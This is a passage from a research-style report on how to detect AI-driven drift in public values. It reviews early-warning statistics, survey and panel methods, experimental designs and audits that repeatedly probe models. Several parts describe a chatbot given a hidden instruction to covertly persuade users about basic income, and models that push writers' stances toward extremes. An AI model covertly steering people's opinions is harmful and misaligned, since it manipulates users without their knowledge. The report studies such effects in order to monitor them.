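The most direct evidence of slower recovery in a whole population comes from the car market. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt change in nature and society, uses the switch to electric vehicles as its case study of signals before a *desirable* shift. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) give the full analysis in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*. They measured the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars on Auto Trader, the UK's largest car-selling website, from January 2018 to July 2023.

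Five events caused spikes in that share: two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage, and two jumps in fuel prices. Boulton and colleagues timed how long the share took to fall three quarters of the way back after each spike. This time grew more than sixfold between the second event, in November 2020, and the fifth, in June 2022. Autocorrelation and variance, measured in two-year sliding windows, also rose, with tau at 0.76 and 0.89 respectively.

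Timing recovery this way works only if the events are comparable. An announcement is over in a day, whereas high fuel prices can last for weeks, so interest may have stayed high because its cause did. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own spike allows for differences between events, but this corrects only for the size of the disturbance, not its duration.

Lennart Baumgärtner, who reviewed the work of Boulton and colleagues for the journal, doubted the statistical tests. A single spike affects every two-year window that contains it, which could explain the sudden jumps in both indicators. The significance test also shuffled the data, so it compared the car market with a series that has no memory rather than a stable system. Boulton and colleagues replied that they had removed the memory intentionally and had varied the window length. When they split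 the data by price, most of the trends were no longer significant.

A second reviewer, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to electric cars on this evidence. The researchers agreed that a tipping point was not yet firmly established and softened their claims. Views of some cheaper electric cars rose sharply around the start of 2023. But many cars from three-year leases reached the second-hand market that spring and prices fell, which could explain much of the rise. According to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026), a companion study of 32 countries found similar signals in the market share of conventional cars.

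In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (2016), Downey, Haas and Shennan used radiocarbon dates to estimate how the populations of early farming societies changed. Autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. Because the study started from known collapses, it cannot show how often these signals rise without a collapse following. It also measured population size rather than beliefs.

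### Opinion polls

The most closely related use of opinion polls concerns US presidents. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, argue that the Republican Party lost California and 17 other states in a way that was hard to reverse. California voted Republican from 1980 to 1988 but turned away from the party in 1992. By 2000 the party had regained its popularity in Texas, but not in California. They point to President George H. W. Bush's approval ratings between March and October 1991 as an early warning, because the ratings fluctuated widely and were highly autocorrelated at a lag of seven days.

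A simpler explanation for the autocorrelation is that Bush's approval peaked after the Gulf War in early 1991 and then declined for months, since a steady decline raises autocorrelation on its own. The paper's methods section does not mention removing the trend. The evidence that the change was irreversible comes from only eight elections per state, and a change in who lived in California would look much the same in the data. Chung and colleagues also forecast that if President Obama's approval stayed near 52%, the Republicans could lose the 2016 election with 175 to 228 electoral votes, but Donald Trump won. This result is stronger evidence against their voting model than against the early-warning signal, but the signal still has only one success, which was found in hindsight.

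Ramos, Shao and colleagues (2014) come closer to studying values in *How does public opinion become extreme?*, which uses polls on religion, abortion and extramarital sex. For each country and year, they compare the share of people who hold a view strongly with the share who hold it at all. On the importance of religion, the two shares rise in proportion until about 20% hold the view strongly, after which the share who hold it strongly rises faster. Their "early-warning signal" is this bend, not a change in recovery. They interpret it as a sign that people are influencing one another and that extreme views may soon spread in cascades.

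The shares can bend in this way even if people don't influence each other. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve, and the threshold for holding a strong view is one standard deviation beyond the threshold for agreeing. If the whole curve shifts, the shares change as follows.

| Share who agree | Share who agree strongly |
|---|---|
| 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 84% | 50% |

Global Tipping Points also cites Winkelmann and colleagues on the potential of polling to provide early warnings. Their paper, *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020), proposes a framework for analysing social tipping. In its example of the Fridays for Future climate protests, it mentions German polls from 2019 that ranked the environment as the most important policy challenge. Those polls show how concerned people were, not how quickly their opinions recovered from disturbances. Global Tipping Points notes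 that surveys are usually too infrequent to identify critical transitions.

A recent model suggests a signal that a single survey could measure. Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, simulate 2,500 people on a grid who copy their neighbours' opinions, especially popular ones, but never return to an opinion they have given up. One new opinion appears in each round. The dominant opinion slowly crumbles into many small ones, until a new one suddenly takes over. The warning sign is fragmentation, the effective number of opinion groups:

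fragmentation = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of all groups).

If 90% of people share one opinion and ten other opinions have 1% each, fragmentation is 1.2. If the dominant opinion shrinks to 50% and the ten others grow to 5% each, fragmentation rises to 3.6. The paper's real data are counts of riots, wars and other disturbances, which cannot show whether opinion fragmented before the disturbances began. The paper also treats rising fragmentation as the warning sign, whereas Qiu and colleagues treat *falling* diversity as an early sign of lock-in. An analyst would therefore need to know which process was under way to interpret a change in diversity.

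### Whether the method carries over to societies

The case for using the method on societies begins with evidence that they can change abruptly. In the 2018 experiment described earlier, groups adopted a new convention once a committed minority exceeded about a quarter of their members. Pananos and colleagues cite vaccine scares as examples outside the laboratory. Whooping cough vaccine coverage in England and Wales fell to 30% in the 1970s, and MMR coverage fell to 80% in the 1990s and 2000s. In northern Nigeria, many people refused the polio vaccine in 2003 and 2004.

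These examples show that behaviour rooted in trust can change quickly, but a quick shift is not necessarily predictable. A vaccine scare may act as a sudden shock, with no loss of stability beforehand. The experimenters likewise added a committed minority all at once. Tipping may also stop at the boundary between social groups. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (2023) cites work on how group identities can undermine tipping. For example, a norm might collapse among one party's supporters but survive among another's.

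In *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (2014), Bentley and colleagues argued against transferring early-warning signals directly to social data. They discuss a study that claimed to find such signals in Twitter activity before Halloween and Christmas. People know when these holidays are and tweet about them more as the dates approach. If tweets increase tenfold and their fluctuations grow in proportion, variance rises a hundredfold. Autocorrelation increases too, so requiring both signals would not prevent a false warning. Scheduled elections, court rulings and product launches could affect survey answers in the same way.

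Autocorrelation can also mislead in quiet periods. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) describes simulations in which autocorrelation stays high because the rumour is barely changing, not because a transition is near.

Bentley and colleagues also describe a change that apparently came without warning. The number of banks in England grew by about 2.7% a year for over 150 years, until 1810, and then shrank by about 1.2% a year for two centuries. This is a weaker objection, because a switch from growth to decline is not necessarily a jump between two stable states, and the theory predicts warning signals only before such jumps.

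Their alternative is to study how people differ, who is connected to whom, and how many others must change before each person does. *Pareto climate economics* (2026) traces this approach to the work of Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter in the 1960s and 1970s. A well-known example from Granovetter shows why averages can hide the risk. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first person riots alone, even though the average number of rioters people wait for has risen by only 0.01. The two crowds would look identical beforehand in a survey and in any record of past fluctuations.

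### People who react to the warning

Unlike lakes, people can notice a trend toward a tipping point and change course. California's vaccination rate began to recover before the state's stricter vaccine law took effect, which suggests that parents responded to the outbreak itself. Expectations can also speed up a shift. Grimalda points out that if governments announced a ban on fossil fuels starting tomorrow, the system would tip overnight. Boulton and colleagues accept that such fast changes could remove any warning, but they argue that regulation of petrol cars has tightened gradually.

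The corrective reaction may be weaker for values. A measles outbreak is a visible harm that most people want to avoid. If AI weakened the norm that humans should make medical decisions, there might be no comparable event, and people who had abandoned the norm might not see its loss as a harm.

Publishing an alarm could change the outcome, which makes a monitor hard to evaluate. In the previous section's example of 200 survey items, 52 gave an alarm and 4 of those were about to shift, as were 6 of the 148 items without an alarm. If publication led people to prevent two of the four shifts, 3.8% of the items with an alarm would shift, compared with 4.1% of those without one. The monitor would look useless even though its warnings had helped prevent two shifts. One possible check is whether the indicators fall after people respond, as Pananos and colleagues expected after the outbreak, but an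 indicator that was high by chance would usually fall too.

An alarm could also bring about the shift it warns of. If people follow a norm mainly because they expect others to, they may abandon it when they hear it is about to collapse. Bentley and colleagues mention financial crises, in which knowledge of a tipping point may affect events without making them more predictable. They also cite experiments in which people cooperated to stay below a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, but were less inclined to when its position was uncertain. Rising autocorrelation and variance do not locate the threshold, so a warning based on them may not persuade people to act.

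## Detecting drift directly and linking it to AI

Rising autocorrelation and variance would look the same whether chatbots, a recession or a new government was weakening a norm. So even a correct alarm would not show whether AI was at least partly causing the coming shift, as it must for the shift to count as value drift. Other methods measure the shift itself or test AI's part in it. Most cannot warn in advance, but several need far less data.

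### Comparing averages

The simplest method is to ask the same question in two surveys and compare the average answers. If each survey has its own random sample of 1,000 people, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045 SD.

The 0.034 SD shift that Velez and colleagues measured after eight weeks of covert persuasion is too small for two such surveys to distinguish from chance. If this shift recurred every eight weeks and accumulated, the total after a year would be 0.22 SD, or about five standard errors.

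The hypothetical yearly shift assumes that the effects of repeated persuasion add up. In an earlier calculation, where half of each push faded every four weeks, the total effect levelled off at about 0.045 SD, only one standard error, however long the persuasion continued. Real surveys are also less precise than the formula suggests. Weighting might leave 1,000 respondents with the precision of 600, and in the polling example the true average fluctuates by about one percentage point, or 0.02 SD. Together, these raise the standard error to 0.064 SD, so the hypothetical yearly shift would be 3.4 standard errors instead of five.

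A pollster with weekly data can detect drift better by pooling the data into quarters. Suppose the average moves by 0.034 SD from one quarter to the next, and the pollster interviews 13,000 people in each. In the stable population of the polling example, that shift would be 1.9 standard errors. Interviewing more people would help only a little, because at this sample size real fluctuations in opinion already contribute slightly more error than sampling does.

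### Running tests for a change in the average

With the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, an analyst can check for drift every week instead of waiting for the end of a quarter. Factories have long used the test to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment, and it works for polls too. Each week, the analyst takes the percentage of people who agree, subtracts the usual level (here 50%) and a small allowance for chance (one point), and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst sets it to zero. An alarm follows when the total reaches a limit fixed in advance, here ten points.

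| Week | Poll result | Above 50%, minus the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 53% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 52% | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 53% | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 51% | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 53% | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 53% | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 52% | 1 | 10 (alarm) |

None of these results is unusual on its own, because a weekly poll of 1,000 people in the stable population typically varies by 1.9 points. Eight in a row above the usual level are much less likely to be due to chance.

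With these settings, an overnight jump of three points would trigger an alarm after about five weeks. A steady drift of 0.1 points a week would trigger one after about five months, when the average had moved only about two points. If weekly results were independent, a false alarm for a rise would occur about once in 35 years. In the stable population, results from consecutive weeks are slightly correlated, so one would occur roughly every five years. If the population lost stability and its opinions began to wander for weeks at a time, such alarms would become much more frequent, and the analyst could not tell from the running total whether opinion had moved permanently.

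The test can detect drift in time to act on it. In an earlier example, a model update made a norm collapse from 99% agreement, and restoring the old version within 17 weeks would have saved the norm. When nearly everyone agrees, the sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people is only about 0.3 points. If that were the only noise, a running total of dissent with an allowance of 0.2 points and a limit of 1.7 would raise an alarm after about six weeks. By then, only six new observations would be available for estimating autocorrelation and variance.

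Change-point tests estimate when the average of a past series moved. The analyst splits the series at every possible week, compares the averages before and after, and picks the split with the largest difference relative to its standard error. Because this picks the largest of many differences, the threshold should be about three standard errors instead of the usual two. With 200 weekly polls of the stable population, a lasting shift of one point halfway through would just meet that threshold. The same 200 polls are barely enough to start looking for a trend in autocorrelation. But a change of survey mode also moves the average, and the test would date that shift just as precisely.

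### Separating lasting change from fluctuation

Panels can help to establish whether a shift lasts. Kiley and Vaisey use people's answers in two earlier interviews to predict their answer in a third:

third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer).

The weight φ shows how much the recent answer matters relative to the old one. Suppose someone answered 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale, and that α is 0 and β is 1 for simplicity. If people fluctuate around a fixed personal baseline, both answers are equally informative, so φ is 0.5 and the prediction is 3. If changes of mind last, only the latest answer matters, so φ is 1 and the prediction is 4. The number β measures how consistently people answer and would be 0 if everyone picked answers at random.

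Like the later study described in the first section, this one found little lasting change in the General Social Survey. Attitudes to gay rights were an exception, and lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults. In the later study, Vaisey and Kiley conclude that the circumstances that cause lasting changes in attitudes seem rare and largely limited to major public events. As a useful check on their method, it correctly classified changes in gun ownership as lasting, since a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

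If a shared AI assistant moved everyone's answers up by the same amount, α in the equation would absorb the whole shift and φ would stay at 0.5. An analyst who looked only at φ would conclude that nothing had changed permanently, so the analyst also has to check the panel's average. A panel measures changes in the average precisely. With 1,000 people whose answers in two waves correlate at 0.8, the change has a standard error of 0.02 SD, less than half that of two separate samples. Further waves can show whether the average returns to its earlier level.

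Measurement error also pushes φ towards 0.5, since a careless answer looks like a brief change of mind. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers disagree about adult change partly because they ask whether people change instead of how much. It proposes a measure of how much they change.

### Separating changed minds from new generations

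A lasting shift in the population may still come from generational replacement. Suppose agreement with a statement rises from 50% to 56% over ten years, while 15% of the adult population is replaced. Of those who die, 35% agreed with the statement, compared with 65% of the young people who reach adulthood. Replacement then accounts for 4.5 points of the rise (0.15 × 30), and people changing their minds accounts for the other 1.5.

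Analysts who have only repeated cross-sectional surveys can follow birth cohorts, such as people born in the 1980s, to estimate how much of a shift comes from generational replacement and how much from people changing their views. If the national average moves but each cohort's average does not, replacement is the likely explanation. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) made a similar separation for 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. Of the variation that time could explain, 54.7% was explained better by the author's year of birth than by the book's year of publication.

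Sudden shifts need no such analysis, because replacement in this example moves the average by less than half a point a year.

### Comparing heavy and light users

None of these methods identifies a cause. The obvious next step is to ask respondents how much they use AI and compare heavy users with light users or non-users. The Pew Research Center (2026) collects suitable data on AI use, most recently from 5,119 US adults in February. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, 51% of them did not use chatbots, and most of the non-users were 50 or older.

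That age gap alone can produce a large difference in values between users and non-users. Suppose half the adults in a country are under 50, and that 70% of this younger half use chatbots and 60% agree with some statement. Among older adults, 30% use chatbots and 40% agree. Even if AI has no effect on anyone, 54% of users will agree, compared with 46% of non-users. This gap of eight points, or 0.16 SD, is nearly five times the effect of the covert persuasion.

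Comparing people of the same age would remove this gap, but people also choose AI for reasons that surveys rarely record. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants thought of a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. AI support received higher ratings than human support only among people who had chosen AI. Outside experiments, researchers mostly see people who got what they chose, so they would wrongly conclude that AI support is better for everyone.

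Shi and colleagues also found that talking to AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had initially wanted it. AI use is therefore partly a result of earlier AI use. If analysts compare only people who were equally willing to use AI at the time of the survey, they may remove some of the influence they are trying to measure.

A link between AI use and people's attitudes can also have other causes. Sheera (2026), in *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*, reports that young Americans use AI more than any other age group and are also the most likely to expect it to harm society. Using AI may have put them off it, or they may have more to lose from it, for example if they are looking for a first job.

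Comparing changes in opinion between AI users and non-users is better than comparing levels, because permanent differences between the groups cancel out. This comparison assumes that both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without AI. That is doubtful when one group is much younger, since young people's attitudes are less settled.

### Model releases and bans

Events outside people's control sometimes change their exposure to AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 to study programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian users' releases of new software fell in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. A ban of a few weeks is useful for studying productivity, but it is a poor test of values, because if AI has already changed what people consider important, removing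 it for a month may not reverse the change.

New model versions are more frequent. Qiu and colleagues used them in their WildChat analysis, but warn that other things that changed over time could still explain the bends they found. Everyone usually gets a new version at once, so if opinion moves in the same week, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the release from the effect of other news.

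A staggered release would help. If a company gave the new version to some regions a few months before others, researchers could compare how opinion moved in the two sets of regions during those months. National news would affect both sets. The order of release should be random, or at least unrelated to how opinion was already moving, and companies would have to disclose it. The effect would also have to be large to be detected. If half the population used the new version and each user moved by 0.034 SD, the regional average would move by 0.017 SD. Even with the 13,000 interviews per quarter described above, that is only about one standard error.

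### Random assignment

Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. Researchers can randomise access, for instance by giving some people a free subscription, or how the AI behaves, as Velez and colleagues did with their hidden instruction. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random half of its users, which would let outside researchers run such experiments on commercial products. They think AI companies are in the best position to run these experiments.

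The main obstacle is the number of people. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect in SD)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). To detect an effect of 0.034 SD, the experiment needs about 13,600 people per group.

Asking people for their views beforehand reduces this number considerably. Most of the variation in final answers comes from lasting differences between people, which baseline answers can predict. If baseline answers predict a share R² of the variation, the required number shrinks by that share.

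| Share of variation that baseline answers predict | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13,600 |
| 50% | 6,800 |
| 80% | 2,700 |

Velez and colleagues had six earlier measurements of each person's views on basic income. Without these and other background data, the standard error would have been around 0.04 SD, too large to detect the effect. Including the data reduced it to 0.018 SD, which implies that they predicted about 80% of the variation. Even so, with final groups of roughly 1,150 and 1,400 people, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD in a two-sided test. Researchers would have to start with about 3,400 people per group to end up with 2,700 at the same 81% response rate.

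Randomising access requires far more people, because many ignore the offer and others use AI without it. If a free subscription raises the share of users by 20 percentage points, the difference between the groups is a fifth of the effect on each new user. The required sample then grows 25-fold, from 2,700 to about 68,000 people per group.

Experiments also have to last long enough. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the persuasion ended because the effect was so small, so their experiment cannot show whether any of the shift was permanent. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026) review longer experiments on people and chatbots, which mostly run for three to twelve weeks. They point out that participants drop out, that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their chats, and that volunteers are unusual.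 Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) enrolled. These participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

### When nobody is unexposed

All these comparisons need one group that AI has influenced less than the other. Such groups are becoming rare. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally. Search engines now also show AI-written answers to people who haven't chosen to use a chatbot.

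People can also be exposed to AI's influence through what others write with it. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested how nine language models change the position a writer takes on 112 propositions. All nine made positions more extreme more often than more moderate. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies the same problem in AI-edited social media posts, which people who avoid AI may still read every day.

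Indirect exposure makes AI's effect look smaller than it is in comparisons of users with non-users. Suppose AI moves its users by 0.10 SD, and they move their friends who do not use it by 0.06 SD. The difference between the two groups is 0.04 SD. If half the population uses AI and the other half are these friends, the population average has moved by 0.08 SD, twice as much. If the friends move as much as the users, the comparison shows no effect.

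Randomising whole towns instead of individuals keeps more of this influence inside each group, but it makes the estimates less precise because people in the same town resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in answers lies between towns and researchers survey 100 people in each, the required sample roughly triples. Randomising the AI's behaviour doesn't require anyone to be unexposed, so it is the most practical design once nearly everyone uses AI. But it can only measure the difference between two versions of AI, not AI's effect on a society compared with having no AI. The best remaining way to estimate that effect is to compare current surveys with ones from before AI was widespread, which nobody can collect later.

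### Probing the models

Researchers also need a record of what AI systems told people at the time. Metaxa and Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2026, propose asking the major models the same questions every day or week and storing the answers. Companies can change a model without notice, and afterwards outsiders cannot find out how it would have answered last year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) makes a similar point about one-off audits, noting that providers can replace a model without changing its name and that they announce changes, if at all, in documents they can edit at any time.

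Some monitors already exist. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AI Watchman, which regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more of the text related to Israel. In September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication, then returned to normal a week later. OpenAI had announced neither change.

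Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily for four months. They divided the questions into those whose answers should change with the news and those whose answers should stay the same. If answers in the second group change, the model or the software around it has probably changed. They found gradual drifts and abrupt shifts, some without any announced update.

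Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so monitoring drift requires measuring how much variation is normal. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 50 yes-or-no prompts on a topic and 20 repeats of each, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points, so a shift of five points would be detectable. Covering 400 topics this way would take 400,000 answers per model each week, which is why they consider cost the most immediate barrier. Using one or two prompts on most topics and many on the few that matter most would reduce the cost.

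Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calibrates such a test against known cases. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference, and models that Kaplan altered by known amounts should show differences that grow with the amount. The method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, but the results can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, up to three quarters of it harmful, the model's answers barely changed as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Monitors therefore have to test models with the settings that people use.

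A model's ordinary drift can be large compared with the differences between models. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several models rated the actions of US presidents in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Ratings from the same model 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 points between different models on the same day. Part of the 25-day difference is variation between attempts.

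Detecting covert persuasion may be much easier in a model than in its users. The chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 ordinary conversations with it would expect three or four such remarks, and could compare them with what the chatbot said before. Measuring the resulting shift in attitudes would take thousands of people. But the auditor would have to imitate real users closely, because the chatbot argued against each person's own view and commercial assistants increasingly adapt to what they remember about each user. An account with no history might therefore reveal little.

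Researchers can mainly use a change in a model to date when any effect on its users could have begun, though the change does not prove that anyone's values have shifted. If probing shows that an assistant's answers on a topic changed in a particular week, researchers can test whether its users' opinions on that topic moved afterwards while opinions on other topics did not. This is more convincing than looking for a cause after opinion has moved, because some model release will nearly always be close enough in time to blame.

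### Tracking the diversity of views

A monitor for lock-in also has to measure the spread of values across people, which surveys do fairly well. If answers follow a bell curve, a survey of 1,000 people estimates the spread with a standard error of 2.2%. A fall of about 6% between two such surveys would be two standard errors of the difference. If the spread across a population fell by 27%, as it did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and stayed there, surveys would easily detect it.

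Chat logs offer much larger samples, but the mix of users changes as a chatbot becomes popular and attracts people with different concerns. If newcomers make up half of all users and their average differs from the early users' average by one standard deviation, the combined group's spread is 12% larger than either group's. This could hide a real loss of diversity within both groups. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their analysis by following the same users, but results obtained this way describe only people who keep using the chatbot. A panel that combines graded questions about values with participants' donated chat logs would show whether people's views are becoming more alike or only their requests are.

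### The methods side by side

The figures below are based on the examples above and assume weekly polls of 1,000 people unless the table gives another number. The delay for early-warning signals is the time needed to collect enough data, since the signals should come before the shift.

| Method | Shift it can see | Data needed | Delay | Identifies AI as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation and variance | Loss of stability before some abrupt shifts | Several years of weekly polls | Up to eight years to build the record | No |
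| Comparing two averages | About 0.1 SD | Two surveys of 1,000 | Until the next survey | No |
| Cumulative sum | A jump of three points, or a drift of 0.1 points a week | Weekly polls | Five weeks for the jump, five months for the drift | No |
| Change-point test | A lasting shift of about one point | 200 weekly polls | About two years after the shift | No, but it gives a date |
| Panel model of lasting change | Lasting changes that differ between people | The same people at least three times | About four years in the General Social Survey | No |
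| Heavy against light users | Differences linked to AI use | A survey or panel that records AI use | Months to years | Weakly, because people choose how much to use |
| Staggered model release | The effect of one new version, if large | Frequent surveys in regions with different release dates | Weeks to months | Yes, if the order of release is random |
| Randomised AI behaviour | 0.034 SD | 2,700 people per group with good baseline answers, 13,600 without | Months | Yes, for the behaviour tested |
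| Probing the models | A five-point change in a model's answers | 1,000 answers per topic each week | Days to weeks | It shows that the AI changed, not that people did |
| Spread across people | A 6% fall in diversity | Two surveys of 1,000 with graded answers | Until the next survey | No |
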